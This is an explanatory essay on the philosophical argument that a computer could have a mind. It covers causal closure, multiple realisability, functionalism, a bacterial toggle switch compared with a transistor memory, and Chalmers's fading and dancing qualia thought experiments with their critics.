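# Causal closure, multiple realisability and the argument that a computer could have a mind

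## The argument, its four premises and its terms

Causal closure of the physical is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Multiple realisability is the thesis that one kind of mental state, such as pain, can occur in physically different kinds of system. One argument that a computer could have a mind uses both theses. The argument is that a brain is a physical thing that runs on chemistry and electricity, that a computer can calculate what the chemistry will do and so can reproduce the brain's pattern of cause and effect, and that anything with that pattern has a mind, whatever it is made of.

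A reviewer of the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, writing in The New York Review of Books, gives the argument in miniature. Chemistry has explained heredity, the reviewer observes, and consciousness can hardly reside in single atoms of carbon or nitrogen, so presumably it resides in the arrangement of the matter. It then seems plausible that any "computer" formally similar to a brain will be conscious. The reviewer admits that perhaps only computers made of neurons can be conscious, and calls the idea unattractive. That is a thin reason for dismissing it, and the argument is easier to judge with every step written out:

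1. Closure. Only physical causes move a brain, and at body temperature these are chiefly chemical and electrical.
2. Computability. A computer can calculate what those causes do, as accurately as needed.
3. Implementation. A computer that runs the calculation has the brain's causal organisation, that is, the same pattern of which parts affect which, and how, leaving aside what the parts consist of.
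4. Organisation. A mind depends only on causal organisation.

Therefore a suitably programmed computer would have the mind that the brain has.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends premises 2, 3 and 4 together in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993 and published almost unchanged. Much of the vocabulary below is his.

### Functionalism, realisers and experience

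Premise 4 belongs to a family of views called functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that what makes something a mental state of a particular type is its role in a system, not its internal constitution. Mousetraps are the usual comparison. Anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) puts it, and if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, anything that does so counts as a memory. The physical state that plays the role in a given system is called its realiser. Some pattern of connections between neurons realises your memory of where you left your keys, but the realiser might be quite different in another animal or a machine. From the 1960s on, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made this possibility of different realisers the main support for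 functionalism.

Computational functionalism is a stronger view: that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind, including experience. Experience here means phenomenal consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) explains this using Thomas Nagel's phrase, that there is "something it is like" to be the system, and gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples.

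The strength of premise 4 depends largely on whether "mind" includes experience. Chalmers divides mental properties into psychological ones, such as learning and belief, which we characterise by what they do, and phenomenal ones, which we characterise by how they feel. For psychological properties, premise 4 comes close to being true by definition. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role among perceptions, desires and actions, then a system with the same causal organisation has the same beliefs, except for any aspects of them that depend on its surroundings. (Knowledge is the clearest exception, because someone moved to a place where the thing they knew is false no longer knows it, even though nothing inside them has changed.) We have no such definition for the taste of chocolate, and Chalmers does not claim one. He defends premise 4 for experience with a thought experiment about replacing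 neurons with chips, which the next section discusses. A reader can therefore accept that a programmed computer would remember, infer and recognise, and still hold that the argument so far does not show that it would feel anything.

### One bit in silicon and in a bacterium

A memory that holds a single bit, 0 or 1, can illustrate what it means for two systems to share causal organisation.

An engineer can build a one-bit memory from two transistors. Each transistor, while it conducts, pulls down the voltage that would switch the other on, so whichever is conducting keeps the other off and the pair stays as it is. If a brief signal shuts off the conducting transistor, the other starts conducting and keeps the first one off after the signal has ended.

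Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000), in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*, built a memory on the same plan out of genes. They put two genes into the bacterium, each of which makes a repressor, a protein that blocks the other gene's promoter (the stretch of DNA where the cell starts to read a gene). Whichever repressor is more abundant stops the other from being made. In one version of the switch, the chemical IPTG disables one repressor and heat disables the other, and a gene for a green fluorescent protein makes the cells glow in one of the two states, which the experimenters called high. McAdams and Arkin (2000) recall that François Jacob and Jacques Monod remarked in 1961 that the known elements of bacterial gene regulation could be connected into many sorts of "circuits", and note that nearly 40 years later the engineering of such circuits was still in its infancy.

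Call the high state 1 and the low state 0, and call the signals "set" and "reset". Both devices then obey one transition table:

| State now | Input | State next | Transistor pair | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | voltages hold | stayed low for the whole test |
| 0 | set | 1 | pair flips | IPTG; flip complete by 6 hours |
| 0 | reset | 0 | no change | stayed low under continued heat |
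| 1 | none | 1 | voltages hold | stayed high for 22 hours after IPTG |
| 1 | set | 1 | no change | stayed high under continued IPTG |
| 1 | reset | 0 | pair flips | heat; 35 minutes or less |

Chalmers calls this relation implementation. A physical system implements a computation when its physical states fall into types that match the formal states one to one, so that each rule of the computation corresponds to a reliable causal transition. The condition covers every row of the table, including rows that are not used on a given occasion. A device that happened to pass through 0, 1, 1, 0 would implement the computation only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs.

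The table treats the whole memory as a single unit, which is too coarse for premise 3. Chalmers prefers a model called the combinatorial-state automaton, in which a state is a list of component states, each normally belonging to a distinct region of the system. Its rules specify how each component's next value depends on the list and the input. For the one-bit memory, the list has two entries, A and B. A is active at the next step only if B is inactive and no signal is disabling A, and the rule for B is the same with A and B swapped. The two memory states are [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Transistors and repressors both fit this description. But Gardner and colleagues point out that a single promoter that stimulates itself could in theory also have two stable states. A cell built that way could match all six rows of the table with one component instead of the toggle's two. It would behave like the toggle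 but have a different causal organisation, so behavioural evidence alone cannot settle whether premise 3 is true of a particular machine.

Nor is a wiring diagram enough. The experimenters modelled the switch with two equations,

du/dt = α₁/(1 + v^β) − u

dv/dt = α₂/(1 + u^γ) − v

where u and v are the concentrations of the two repressors, α₁ and α₂ the rates at which the cell makes them, and β and γ measure how steeply each promoter shuts down as its repressor accumulates. The subtracted terms stand for loss by breakdown and dilution. Two stable states exist only if at least one of the exponents is greater than 1 and the two production rates are in rough balance. Of the six variants that Gardner and colleagues built, five held their bit. The sixth, with the same elements in the same arrangement, fell back to the low state once they removed the IPTG, probably because one promoter was too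 strong for its weaker repressor. The "and how" in the definition of causal organisation is there for cases like this one: the strengths of the connections belong to the organisation as much as the connections do.

The labels 0 and 1, however, are a free choice. Campero and colleagues describe an electrical gate that computes AND if 5 volts means 1 and OR if 5 volts means 0. Partly because of cases like this, some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about what a physical system computes. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, holds that a system never implements a computation intrinsically, but only when an observer ascribes one to it. The toggle is a reason for some caution about this view. Swapping the labels turns "set" into "reset", but each repressor still suppresses the other, and this mutual suppression is what the two devices have in common.

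The transistor pair and the bacterium have little in common apart from the table. The transistor pair switches in far less than a millionth of a second. The bacterium takes hours to go from low to high, because the cells must grow until they dilute the disabled repressor. It also feeds, divides, passes its state to its descendants and glows green. Sharing the table doesn't give the transistors any of these features, but they are just as good a memory without them.

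Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if every change that preserves a system's causal organisation also preserves the property. Being a one-bit memory is an organisational invariant, but on Chalmers's own account most properties are not. Digestion is not one, because if the parts of a gut were replaced one by one with pieces of metal that kept the same causal pattern, the gut would eventually stop breaking down food. Flying is not one either, because an aeroplane keeps its causal organisation on the ground. Premise 4 therefore amounts to the claim that having a mind is an exception, as being a one-bit memory is.

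### What closure leaves unproved

None of the other three premises follows from premise 1, even if causal closure holds without qualification and no soul or vital force ever moves a molecule in anyone's head. People sometimes rely mainly on closure when they present the argument, saying that the brain is only physics and so a computer could do what it does.

Causal closure does not entail computability, because a law can be wholly physical even if no algorithm can track it. Penrose (1990) argues that there could be room, within physical laws, for "an action that is not algorithmic", and thinks it likely to arise only where present physics has an important gap. He may well be wrong about the brain, but he can consistently keep closure and give up computability. Ruling out his position requires a further claim about what the laws are like, which the physicist David Deutsch supplies in an essay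 carried by the Oxford Martin School (2012). Deutsch holds that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do, and he infers that artificial general intelligence must be possible. If his physics is right, this is a strong argument about what a machine could do, but it still needs premises 3 and 4 to support a conclusion about experience.

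Premise 3 does not follow from closure either, even with computability added. Gardner and colleagues solved their two equations on an ordinary computer. Its memory held numbers for u and v, which rose and fell roughly as the repressors did. In the bacterium one repressor acts on the other's gene, but in the computer the number for u alters the number for v only because a processor reads the first, follows an instruction and writes the second. An author on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2014) makes this the main objection, arguing that in a brain event A simply causes event B, whereas in a computer "there's always a script involved". Chalmers answers that the running machine is also a physical system, whose circuits and voltages affect one another much as neurons do. Accurate prediction does not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the computer's numbers are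 correct.

Digestion shows that premise 4 does not follow from the other three together. The gut is as physical as the brain, its chemistry looks no harder to calculate, and a machine could copy its causal organisation, but the machine would not digest anything. Anyone who thinks minds differ from digestion in this respect needs an argument based on some feature of minds.

Closure plays a narrower role in the argument. If physical causes are sufficient for everything that happens in a brain, a calculation that includes all of them omits nothing that affects what the brain does. Strictly, a weaker premise would be enough. Chalmers lists three discoveries that would count against his view: that the fundamental laws are not computable and this affects cognition, that cognition depends on infinitely precise quantities, or that a non-physical substance with non-computable workings mediates cognition.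 A soul whose workings were computable would refute premise 1 but would not obviously weaken the case for machine minds, because a programmer could include those workings in the program.

### A shorter route, and a second sense of closure

Simulating the chemistry of a whole brain would take an enormous amount of computation, and most people who expect computers to have minds do not think it necessary. They expect that a program could leave out the molecules and track something coarser, such as which neurons fire and when.

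In *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean (2024) distinguishes "theoretical" computational functionalism, the claim that an arbitrarily detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious, from a "practical" version. The practical version claims that a coarse-grained simulation, running at the brain's own speed on a classical computer that fits on the surface of the Earth, would have the same experience as the brain. This requires a level of description simple enough for such a computer to simulate. The level must also be "causally closed" from the details below it, so that its past states suffice to predict its future ones. Finally, it must encode everything about the brain's experience, so that someone who knew how brain states correspond to experiences could read the experience off. An argument based on such a level would use it where premises 1 and 2 use chemistry, and would apply premises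 3 and 4, otherwise unchanged, to neurons instead of molecules.

In premise 1, causal closure means that nothing non-physical is needed to account for a physical event, but in McLean's second condition it means that a level of description needs nothing from the levels beneath it. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and readers who commented on McLean's post understood the term differently. One took it to be mainly about the soul not existing, another said it formalises the idea that one can think about neurons without simulating atoms, and a third took it to mean that no outside influence enters the program. A fourth objected that a brain constantly takes in sights and sounds and so could not be closed at all, and McLean replied that his definition allows an algorithm to have inputs. In this report, "causal closure of the physical" refers to the meaning in premise 1. A "closed level" is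 one that meets McLean's condition, so someone can predict its future from its own past and its inputs, without details from the levels beneath it.

The bacterium illustrates the difference. Most of the time the six-row table is a closed level: someone who knows that a cell is in state 0 and is about to get a full dose of IPTG for six hours can predict state 1 without counting molecules. The equations are also a closed level, slightly lower down. Each production rate α combines the binding of enzymes, the copying of the gene, the binding of ribosomes and several other steps that the equations do not follow individually. But when Gardner and colleagues grew cells in IPTG at concentrations close to the switching threshold, around 40 micromolar, natural fluctuations in gene expression caused some cells to jump to the high state while others, with the same starting state and dose, stayed low.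 So the table is not closed near the threshold, although the physical world is as closed there as anywhere else.

So one can accept premise 1 with complete confidence and still reject the shorter route. McLean does roughly this. He takes a materialist position for the sake of argument and concludes that the brain probably has no level that meets his three conditions, because whether a neuron fires depends on too many biophysical details. Computers have such levels because engineers put them there. An essay in The New Atlantis explains that each layer of a computer requires the layer below it but could work with a different one in its place. Whether evolution left anything similar in the brain is a question for neuroscience. McLean also grants that closure of a level comes in degrees, and an approximately closed level might be enough for a mind, if not for the same mind. If no such level exists,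 the longer route through the full chemistry is still open, however much computation it requires.

### Who denies which premise

The same objection can be aimed at more than one premise. Campero and colleagues, who sort 14 objections to consciousness in digital machines, observe that someone who says there is more to the brain than firing neurons might mean that the computation is too complex to run, that it has to be analog, that the neurochemistry itself matters, or only that programmers need a different algorithm. With that caution, the main camps divide as follows.

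Computational functionalists accept all four premises, though they differ over how much of the brain's detail belongs to the organisation that matters.

Dualists such as the neurobiologist John Eccles deny premise 1. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Eccles believes that God attaches a soul to the fetus at about three weeks.

Penrose denies premise 2. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, he applies this denial to conscious understanding but allows that a computer could do a lot of what the brain does.

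People who hold that a simulation only describes a mind deny premise 3, because they think the program represents the brain's causal organisation but the computer does not have it.

Proponents of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal power of a system's physical connections, also deny premise 3 for ordinary digital computers.

Biological naturalists, of whom John Searle is the best known, can accept that a computer could simulate everything a brain does and still deny premise 4. They think consciousness depends on properties of living matter that ordinary computers lack.

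## The functionalist view that the same causal organisation gives the same mind

Premise 4 grew out of an argument about animals. In the middle of the twentieth century several philosophers, including J. J. C. Smart, held that pain is a state of the brain, much as temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) accepts the form of this claim. People can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, so even if pain is a brain state, they could know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains. But Putnam doubts that any brain state is the right one to identify with pain.

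A theorist who identifies pain with a physical-chemical state must find one that mammals, reptiles and molluscs are in exactly when they are in pain. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain must also have this state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain could have it. Putnam concedes that evolution might have produced the same state in different species, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cells. But the theorist makes the same claim about every mental state, so one counterexample is enough to refute the theory, and Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, for instance, has a different physical basis in an octopus and in a mammal. He refuses to take seriously the reply that "this state or that one" could be defined as a single physical state.

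Putnam's own hypothesis is that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He models an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a device with a table that gives, for every state and every set of sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and of each movement. The table defines the states only through these probabilities and does not specify what they consist of. An organism that can feel pain has a table of a certain kind, probably one with something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage. It is in pain when those sensors send it inputs that rank very low in its preferences. Putnam adds that no part of the organism may have such a table of its own, so that a swarm of bees does not count as a single organism that feels pain. This condition is in tension with premise 4, because it makes whether the whole feels anything depend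 on the nature of its parts.

The evidence for the hypothesis comes from how we recognise these states. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it looked for water and stopped looking once it had drunk. Putnam observes that similar behaviour in two species is some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, finds the same pattern well outside psychology. Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good, applies whether people pay with wampum, dollar bills or cheques. Each payment is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But a physical description that covered all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or", and physics has no law about the things on that list as a group. Fodor accepts what he calls token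 physicalism, the claim that every event the sciences describe is a physical event. He rejects the further claim that every kind of event in psychology's laws must match a kind in neurology or physics. So a functionalist can hold that everything that happens in a person's head is physical without expecting neuroscience to find a single kind of physical event that all pains belong to.

Laws also have to cover cases that could arise but have not. Fodor thought it increasingly likely that automata could fit the descriptions psychology uses while fitting no neurological description at all. If so, even a perfect match between pain and some brain state in every living animal would be an accident of which animals there happen to be. (Jaegwon Kim later drew a less comfortable lesson, that a kind with no physical unity may have no causal powers of its own.)

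### Do the realisers really differ?

Putnam and Fodor wrote before neuroscientists knew much about how particular mental capacities work. Half a century ago, Fodor remarked that there were no firm data for any but the grossest matches between mental and neural states. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that philosophers had compared minds and brains at different levels of detail. "Hungry" is loose enough to describe both an octopus and a mammal, while a description of a brain down to its chemistry is so strict that no two human brains satisfy the same one. When the two descriptions are equally coarse, many of the differences disappear, and neuroscientists do map corresponding brain areas across species and learn about human vision from monkeys. Putnam's wording is open to this objection, because he expects hunger and thirst to have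 similar transition probabilities across species only "within wide and ill defined limits" but doesn't allow the brain-state theorist the same latitude.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), set a stricter test. Two systems are different realisers of one state only if they do the same thing in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design fail this test because the difference in metal does not affect how they pull a cork. Polger and Shapiro argue that most of the stock examples also fail, because either the physical differences are similarly irrelevant or the mental states differ as well.

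Functionalists can accept much of this. A coarse description of part of a brain, such as "the area that detects motion", already classifies tissue by what it does, so a human and an octopus that match at that grain match in organisation, as a functionalist would expect. Surveys of living animals are also irrelevant to which machines are possible. More importantly, premise 4 concerns only systems that share their causal organisation down to a fine grain, and no octopus shares that with a human. Even if octopus hunger and human hunger had only their name in common, a silicon copy of a human brain could still have human hunger. The empirical critics have removed an encouraging precedent for premise 4, but they have not produced a counterexample to it.

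The argument from animals has a more serious gap when it is applied to experience. In *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean asks how anyone knows that octopus pain feels like human pain. The evidence is that both make an animal avoid harm, but inferring the same feeling from the same role assumes the functionalism that the argument is meant to prove. Putnam therefore has a good case about hunger as zoologists use the word, but a much weaker one about how hunger feels.

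### From the same physics to the same reports

A functionalist who leaves experience aside can get a long way on physics alone. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, does so with what he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.

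Therefore there will be such intelligence before long, unless a disaster, a ban or plain disinclination gets in the way.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and "before long" means within centuries. Chalmers supports the first step on the grounds that every organ appears to be a system of law-governed parts, and the second with what amounts to premise 2. The third is true almost by definition, because he stipulates that intelligence here means behaviour and dispositions to behave. This sets aside the objection of John Searle and Ned Block that an emulated brain might have no mind. Penrose, J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus deny that a computational machine could match human thought. Chalmers answers that engineers need not use a computational machine, because if the brain uses some non-algorithmic quantum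 process, an artificial system could use it too. His conclusion then applies to machines in general, not specifically to computers.

An emulated brain would say that it was conscious and describe the taste of chocolate if its original did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, tries to infer from this talk that the emulation would be conscious.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*, begins with zombies, which philosophers define as beings identical to us atom for atom but without experience. When you attend to your own awareness, you remark on it in your head, and you may then say or type the same thing. The typing is a physical event with physical causes. If the word "consciousness" refers to anything, he argues, it refers to something among those causes, so nobody could remove consciousness and leave every atom where it was.

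Yudkowsky then extends the argument to changes that do move atoms. Suppose someone across the room holds a switch, connected to nothing, and announces that flipping it will end your consciousness. The switch still affects you through gravity. If it weighs one gram and is ten metres away, it accelerates your body by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared, or roughly half the diameter of a neutron per second per second. That is far below the thermal jostling in a warm brain, so the switch is very unlikely to disturb whatever makes you talk about consciousness. The extended principle is that a change that leaves the causes of your talk about consciousness much as they were should not end your consciousness. This is a principle about what it is reasonable to expect. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is weaker than the claim about identical atoms, but it covers many more cases.

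Yudkowsky builds up to a case in which tiny robots learn the behaviour of your neurons and replace them one at a time, between one spike and the next. He presents it as a debate. Albert says that you will go on talking about consciousness for exactly the same reasons as before. Bernice says that the robots are a "Zombie Master", an outside cause that makes an unconscious body talk. Charles thinks that the result will be conscious but will be a different person. Yudkowsky sides with Albert and leaves his reasons to later essays.

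Causal closure supports part of Albert's argument. If each robot has the same effects on its neighbours as the neuron had, nothing non-physical can make the patient speak differently, so the patient's reports stay the same. Whether the causes of those reports also stay the same depends on how we describe them. With the switch, the same neurons go on firing for the same reasons, whereas the robots replace the neurons, and the causes are the same only in the sense that something else now plays the neurons' role. Anyone who counts that as enough is assuming premise 4.

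If a car's owner swaps the petrol engine for an electric motor with exactly the same torque at every moment, the wheels turn as before. Combustion no longer turns them, but nobody would conclude that it never had any effect. Bernice can say the same about experience. In an ordinary brain, a living process makes people talk about experience, and after the operation something else does. On this view, experience has plenty of effects for as long as it lasts, contrary to Albert's accusation that Bernice believes in "epiphenomenal" facts, meaning facts with no effects. It would also be no coincidence that the patient kept making the same claims, since the robots copied those claims from someone of whom they were true.

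### Fading qualia

To rule out Bernice's view, one has to find a problem with it midway through the operation, when the brain is part neuron and part machine. Chalmers (1995) looks for one in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. (Qualia are the qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) He defends a principle of organisational invariance, which says that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same experiences. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to settle everything the system is disposed to do, and for a brain he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, because a sleeping twin with your organisation does not share your waking experience.

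Critics usually attack the principle with outlandish examples. Block imagined the population of China arranged so as to copy the organisation of a brain, and Searle imagined a set of water pipes. Surely, they suggest, nothing there would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that 10¹¹ neurons do. Since intuition is no guide in either direction, he proposes to find out what someone would have to believe in order to reject the principle. The argument runs as follows:

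1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon duplicate with your functional organisation, has no experience.
2. Imagine a series of systems that leads from you to Robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron, taking in the same electrical and chemical signals and sending out the same ones. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and talk to each other digitally. As the patches of silicon grow, chemistry survives only at their edges, and at last nowhere.
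3. Every system in the series behaves as you would, because each has your organisation. Experience is vivid at your end and absent at Robot's.
4. So at some point it vanishes in a single step, or else it fades over many.
5. If it vanishes in a single step, a whole field of experience depends on one neuron, or on a few molecules if the surgeon works at a finer scale. The laws of nature contain no such jumps anywhere else.
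6. If it fades, some system along the way is conscious but only dimly. Call him Joe. At a basketball game where you would see bright red uniforms and hear a roar, Joe sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble, and where you would have a throbbing headache he has a slight twinge. Yet he says that the red is bright and the noise tremendous, and in so far as a belief is a functional state he believes it.
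7. Joe is awake, attentive and rational, and he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. It is much more plausible that no such person is possible and that Robot was conscious all along.

Chalmers claims only that Joe would be unlike anyone we know of, not that he is a contradiction. People's experience fades when they fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is intact. He also rejects the comparison with the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, because he allows that experience might come in degrees and objects only to what the intermediate degrees would be like.

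Searle had considered a similar operation and imagined a different patient, who goes blind as the chips go in, wants to cry out, and hears his own voice calmly report a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true, but he no longer controls what he says. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce those beliefs, because the surviving neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and Searle would hardly attribute the patient's dismay to the chips. This seems right as far as it goes, and it leaves opponents of the principle having to defend the possibility of a patient like Joe, who notices no change. Rosa Cao doubts that anything except a neuron could do a neuron's job. This would not refute the principle either, since it would only mean that there were no silicon duplicates for the principle to apply to.

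The argument also applies if a surgeon replaces neurons with tiny people instead of chips. Fewer and fewer people could then do the work, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single clerk did all of it. Chalmers accepts that this system has your experiences, though the clerk does not, as long as the causal organisation survives among the marks on paper. Putnam's clause about swarms would have ruled out the earlier stages, where the parts are people who can feel pain.

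### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where you see red. The fading argument cannot rule this out, because a patient whose reds gradually shift towards blue could still be right about how bright his colours are and how many shades he can tell apart. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument to rule it out.

The series from you to Robot can be divided into ten stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in experience while at most a tenth of the brain differs in material. For simplicity, suppose one of the two is you, who sees red, and the other is Bill, who sees blue. A surgeon copies the silicon circuit that distinguishes Bill from you, puts the copy in your head as a backup, and adds a switch that connects either your own tissue or the backup to the rest of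 your brain. You see red while your own tissue is connected. When the backup is connected, you are physically just like Bill apart from some disconnected tissue, so you see blue. If someone flips the switch back and forth, your experience of the apple on your desk alternates between red and blue, but you notice nothing because the rest of your brain receives the same signals throughout. Chalmers finds it close to incredible that anyone could pay full attention to such a change and miss it.

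He adds that if experience depended on material details in this way, our own qualia might be dancing now, since the molecules in a brain are constantly being replaced. This argument works only against views on which any change of material could matter. A biological naturalist can tie experience to some general feature of living cells that persists as their molecules are replaced, and so agree that nobody's qualia are dancing now.

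Chalmers lists several loopholes in his argument. It allows small differences in experience, such as that between two neighbouring shades of dark red, and differences at the edge of the visual field, where the person is not paying attention. The replaced part of the brain also has to be small, because if a switch exchanged half the brain, one might say that the result was a new person, who would remember no change. Another loophole, speed, is particularly relevant to computers, because a simulated brain may run much slower than a living one, and a slow circuit will not work as part of a fast brain. Chalmers proposes running the experiment on a slowed-down version of the brain, and thinks it would be arbitrary for a change of speed to alter the colours someone experiences when nothing else can.

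In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing qualia argument stronger than the fading qualia argument. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Chalmers now puts more weight on fading qualia.

### A law of nature

Chalmers is not a materialist. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, notes that Chalmers believes consciousness is irreducible and uses the thought experiments to show that this does not prevent a computer from being conscious. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his work on the singularity, Chalmers writes that consciousness seems to be a "further fact" about a system. Complete knowledge of a mouse's physical structure would not tell us what it is like to be the mouse, or whether it is like anything.

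Chalmers regards the principle of organisational invariance as a law of nature, like the law of gravity, that connects two different things, organisation and experience. He thinks a world with the same organisation as ours but no experience is conceivable, though it is not the actual world. He calls his position nonreductive functionalism and considers it compatible with some kinds of physicalism and with property dualism, the view that physical things also have non-physical properties. Someone can therefore expect a computer to have experiences without being a materialist. Yudkowsky thinks it is impossible to remove consciousness while leaving every atom unchanged, whereas Chalmers thinks the idea is at least coherent, but both expect that replacing neurons with chips that play the same causal role would preserve consciousness.

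A law of nature needs the same kind of support as other laws, and here that support is the observed regularity that conscious, rational beings are generally right about their own experience. So far, people have observed this regularity only in beings whose brains are made entirely of living cells.

### Whether the patient is a witness

Eric Schwitzgebel has turned this into what he calls an audience problem, which McLean adopts. Chalmers is addressing people who doubt that Robot, the final patient, is conscious, and who therefore already disbelieve its report of seeing bright red. The surgeon chose chips with the same outputs as the neurons, so a half-replaced patient will give the same report whatever the patient experiences. People who distrust Robot's report seem to have no more reason to trust this one.

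Chalmers can reply that he does not offer Joe's word as evidence. Joe is conscious by hypothesis, and Chalmers argues that conscious people who reason normally are not so badly mistaken about their own experience. Robot is different because, if it has no experience, there is nobody there to be mistaken. The dispute is then whether what holds for people with ordinary brains also holds for people with half their brain replaced. Block denies that Joe's mind is working normally, because the processes by which he judges his own experience misfire every time. One could respond that Joe must be healthy because his functional organisation is the same as yours, but this assumes that health depends on organisation alone, and Block reasonably calls it question-begging. Mogensen agrees, but suspects that someone will repair the argument, because Joe is bizarre whatever one calls his condition.

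The objection has more force against Chalmers's remark about the switch. He says that one could, in principle, install the circuit and see what happens. He would report a constant red throughout, and he says this would be evidence that was hard to dispute seriously, though not proof. But he has just explained that he would give the same report if his qualia were dancing. Both hypotheses predict the report with certainty, so it is not evidence for either.

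### Experience with no definite boundary

Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a biological theorist can reject organisational invariance without accepting that a case like Joe's is possible. Suppose that the vivid experience of the basketball game is a certain pattern of activity across a whole living brain. The surgery preserves the pattern and changes only the material that carries it. Partway through, it is indeterminate whether the mixture of cells and chips is still a brain, and therefore whether the pattern is brain activity and whether the patient has the vivid experience. But the patient definitely does not have a different, fainter experience at any stage. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

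If this is right, nobody in the series is definitely conscious and also wrong about what his experience is like. A patient in the middle may insist that he is definitely conscious when it is indeterminate whether he is, but we have no agreed cases of indeterminate consciousness from which to learn how such people would judge themselves. The dancing argument, when used against someone who thinks that silicon has no experience, seems to fail for the same reason. Switching to the backup circuit makes it slightly less clear that the patient is conscious, but no new colour appears for him to notice.

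Some philosophers hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary which we cannot discover. On that theory, removing one particular neuron turns a brain into a non-brain, and vivid experience stops at that point. Mogensen thinks that even this is less strange than Chalmers makes it sound. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly in fainter and fainter pencil, the socks described stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. Experience also represents things, and what carries the representation could likewise decay while the colours represented stayed bright.

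Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez have defended sudden disappearance differently, with a model that Mogensen criticises. In it, the vividness H of someone's experience obeys

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. Vividness is steady where the right-hand side is zero, that is, at H = 0 or where H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. The second expression has real values only while L is at least −¼. At that limit H is about 0.71, and for any smaller L the only steady value is zero, so the loss of one more neuron can take a person from fairly vivid experience to none. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. He also points out that H does not jump: it slides down through all the values between, and the model does not settle whether the slide is fast or slow. For as long as it lasts, the patient is in Joe's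 position.

Mogensen's own proposal assumes that the parts of a conscious state are conscious only as parts of the whole, so a patient's hearing cannot remain definitely conscious if his sight does not. Mogensen needs this assumption because the surgeon might replace all the neurons that encode vision before touching any others. One would otherwise expect the patient to still hear and smell but be definitely blind, while insisting that he can see. Ordinary blindness from damage to the visual cortex does not refute the assumption, because in that case the remaining activity is all neural and forms a whole that lacks visual information.

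This holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it with some caveats, so it is difficult for him to object. One of the main reasons to reject it comes from theories such as Victor Lamme's, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Such activity need not be available for report, so anyone who accepts such a theory already has reason to doubt that people are reliably right about their experience. Mogensen admits that there may be other reasons to reject holism that would leave the fading argument intact.

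A more serious objection to Mogensen's account is that it allows borderline consciousness. If a patient whose brain is half silicon complains of a headache, there may be no fact about whether the patient is suffering. Many philosophers, including Searle and Chalmers, find it hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether someone is having an experience. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually from single cells, and that a sharp first moment of consciousness during that process is no easier to believe. Anyone who thinks that consciousness is a kind of brain activity should also expect it to be as vague as "brain activity" is. It would be unfair to assume, in an argument against biological theorists, that borderline consciousness is impossible, so they need not accept premise 4 just because patients with half-silicon brains say they are conscious.

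Chalmers's remaining claim is about the burden of proof. *Mind Uploading* argues that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but nobody knows how neurons could be either, so without a known difference in principle we should assume by default that both can. Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He may be right, but they would behave normally whether or not they were conscious. The default is reasonable as long as nobody can point to a difference between neurons and chips that plausibly matters to experience, but biological naturalists believe they can point to one.

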